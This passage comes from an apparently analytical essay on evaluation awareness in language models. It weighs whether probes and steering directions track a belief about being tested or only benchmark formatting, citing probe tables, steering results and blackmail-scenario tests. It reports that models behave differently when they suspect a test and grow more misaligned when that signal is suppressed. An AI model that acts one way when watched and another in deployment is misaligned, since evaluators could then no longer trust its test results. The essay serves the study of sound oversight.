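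A belief depends on the model's evidence, which may be misleading, so the staged versions must contain some clue that they are staged. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use. Such tasks are valuable for finding out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but they would be useless as the staged, natural version here, because the belief description would also predict a weak signal.

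The clue also has to avoid testing vocabulary, because a detector might respond to a phrase like "program will score". The researcher would need several such clues, such as an impossible date or place. Even then, the signal could represent "this is artificial" rather than "this is a test". A scene from a novel, which is invented but not a test, would help distinguish the two.

Someone who favours the belief description could say that the signal was strong for the pasted worksheet because the model wrongly believed it was being tested. This is the disjunction problem again, since any unexpected activation can be called an error. One way to limit such explanations is to give the model the lettered question first, and then a sentence about the bottle. If the signal tracks a belief that responds to evidence, it should weaken after that sentence, even though the format hasn't changed.

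### Probes when format and context come apart

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried the four-cell design on probes. Two cells held benchmark questions and the opening messages of real user conversations, matched for length. For the third, a language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions. The fourth held evaluation prompts in a casual format, which were the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. The table shows how often two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

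| Prompt | Probe trained on benchmarks and user messages | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average across the rows, changing the format shifted the rate by 97 percentage points for the probe with the usual training, and changing the context shifted it by 2. For the probe trained on all four kinds, format shifted the rate by 3 points and context by 96. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on the usual probe, so it was responding to layout, not style.

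Devbunova concludes from the second probe's success that the model does represent context, which seems too strong. An opening line of conversation gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, yet the probe classified every one as an evaluation. Both kinds of "real use" prompt came from the same collection of user conversations, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. The opening lines were also shorter than the other prompts. Devbunova acknowledges that the opening lines are only an approximation. A better experiment would need casual prompts that contain evidence of a test.

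Devbunova's results weaken earlier work that trained probes on test and deployment prompts without separating the two factors. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These controls are sensible, but none would detect a probe that responds to lettered options. Devbunova also reports that the probes from Nguyen's team consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations, whereas her own two probes flagged none of 920 safety prompts.

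Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models directly whether a text came from an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation prompt ranks above a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of 37 models scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Among benchmark-format prompts, Gemma recognised over 90% of the evaluation prompts but also mistook nearly all the user prompts for evaluations.

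In another of their experiments, rewording a set of questions about oversight cut the accuracy of Gemma's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal code for evaluation that doesn't depend on format. The experiment shows that the probe didn't rely on exact phrases, but it may have relied on subject matter, which rewording preserves. This probe wasn't tested on the four-cell data. In what they call an exploratory check, the team looked for sparse autoencoder features behind a similar direction in a small Gemma model. Most of the features that differed strongly between contexts were about formatting.

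Another way to control for format is to build the direction from nearly identical prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs that differed only in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated user conversations from an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions didn't separate them. Format can't have shaped the direction, but it may have helped separate the two sets of test prompts, which differed in format as well as purpose.

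The separation was already present in Olmo models that had only learned to predict text, and it became clearer with fine-tuning. Telling kinds of document apart helps a model predict text whether or not it has beliefs about its own situation, so the early separation can easily be explained as recognition of test-like text. Fine-tuning could still have turned that recognition into something more like a belief.

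Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the signal was strongest on the prompts where a model said it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was below the peak for random directions. This is only weak evidence against the belief description, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no verbalised awareness, which left little variation to correlate with the signal.

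The strongest evidence against simple format recognition comes from scenarios without a benchmark layout. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that, in scenarios like the blackmail test, awareness in open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the setting was. Judging plausibility requires some understanding of what the task is for, but it doesn't require concluding that someone is running a test.

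### Does changing the signal change behaviour?

If a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, suppressing that belief should make it behave worse. Anthropic has tried this before releasing several models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation-related directions reduced verbalised awareness and sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the change at 0% to 8%.

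Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a release, as finding "modest increases" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour when researchers inhibited the signal. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model verbalised evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The card described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

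These experiments suggest that something along the steered direction affects the model's behavior, but they don't show what it represents. One contrast Hua mentions is between a scenario introduced as fiction and one introduced as real. Suppressing a representation of fiction could change whether a model blackmails someone, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

Steering can also change behaviour by disturbing the model, so the size of an effect means little without a control. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along an evaluation direction and found that success rates for harmful requests moved by 7.5 percentage points, while matched random vectors had no such effect. But random vectors are a weak control, because adding one barely changes the activation along any particular direction that later layers read. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random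 direction and any given one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

A stricter control uses a direction with a real but irrelevant meaning. According to gentic.news, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model, using the blackmail scenario, and found that directions unrelated to evaluation changed its behaviour as much as the evaluation directions did. If this holds for other models, an increase such as 0% to 8% can't be attributed to lost awareness without subtracting the effect of an irrelevant direction. If the irrelevant direction alone raised the rate to 6%, lost awareness could account for only the remaining 2 points.

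The direction of the effect is also a problem for the belief description. Nayan's team made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests by steering it towards "evaluation", and less willing by steering it towards "deployment". Describing the situation in the prompt produced a different pattern. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% with no framing, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were adjusting their behaviour to whether they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any mention of consequences makes them more careful.

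Models may also distinguish between kinds of test. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* contrasts prompts about an automated grader with prompts about a human evaluator, and reports that steering towards the automated grader made behaviour worse. Both prompts describe a test, so "the model believes it is being tested" would be too coarse to predict the difference. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that the effect of steering on safety behaviour varies between models. They say they don't intend any analogy with human awareness.

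Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the behaviour they want to detect. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (annotations in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering then made the model act during evaluations as though it were deployed. Type hints have nothing to do with caution, so a general tendency towards careful answers can't explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that steering can switch off a response to evaluation cues. It doesn't show whether a naturally trained model has a similar state, or whether the planted state is a belief or a learned reaction to the cues.

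### Acting on the signal before anyone knows what it means

Developers have to make some decisions before this is settled. According to a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic left the full results of three families of extreme scenarios out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected unverbalised awareness to be high too, so it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

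Those decisions don't depend on which description is right. Whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test-like format or because it believes it is being watched, it will behave differently in deployment, so its good score is a poor guide to real use. Making the evaluation more realistic is also a reasonable response under either description. Evaluators who waited for proof that the model believes it is being tested would be publishing scores they already had reason to doubt.

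The description matters much more when someone relies on a *weak* signal. Suppose a developer rewrites an evaluation until the signal disappears. If the signal tracked belief, the model no longer suspects a test. But if it tracked format, the developer has only removed the lettered options and stock phrases, and the model may still work out from the plot that Kyle is fictional. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators could treat the absence of a worrying explanation as exoneration.

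What the signal represents also matters when it is suppressed. Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 4.6 card raises the possibility that the signal is part of how the model recognises misuse. Suppressing it might then produce harmful answers that the model would not give in deployment, where the signal is intact. A developer who used the steered model's behaviour to predict its behaviour in deployment would overestimate the danger, and might retrain the model to fix a fault that the steering had caused.

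A strong evaluation-awareness signal is a good reason to doubt a reassuring test result, but a weak signal is a much poorer reason to trust one, because on the blackmail evaluation the autoencoder's measure missed suspicions that Opus 4.6 had already put in writing.
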